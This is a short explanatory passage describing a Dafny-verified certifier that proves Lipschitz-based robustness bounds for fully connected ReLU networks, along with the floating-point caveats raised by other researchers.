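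Their own certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about a program's code. The certifier computes upper bounds on the norms of all layers but the last and multiplies them together. For each pair of classes, it multiplies this product by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix. It certifies an output only if the winning score leads each other score by more than that pair's bound times the radius. The proof covers the bounds and the final comparison, and the program uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot make a constant too small.

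This certifier works for fully connected ReLU networks, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. Brau and colleagues warn that for larger designs such as LipNeXt, which uses reduced precision to save computation, the constant's validity depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.
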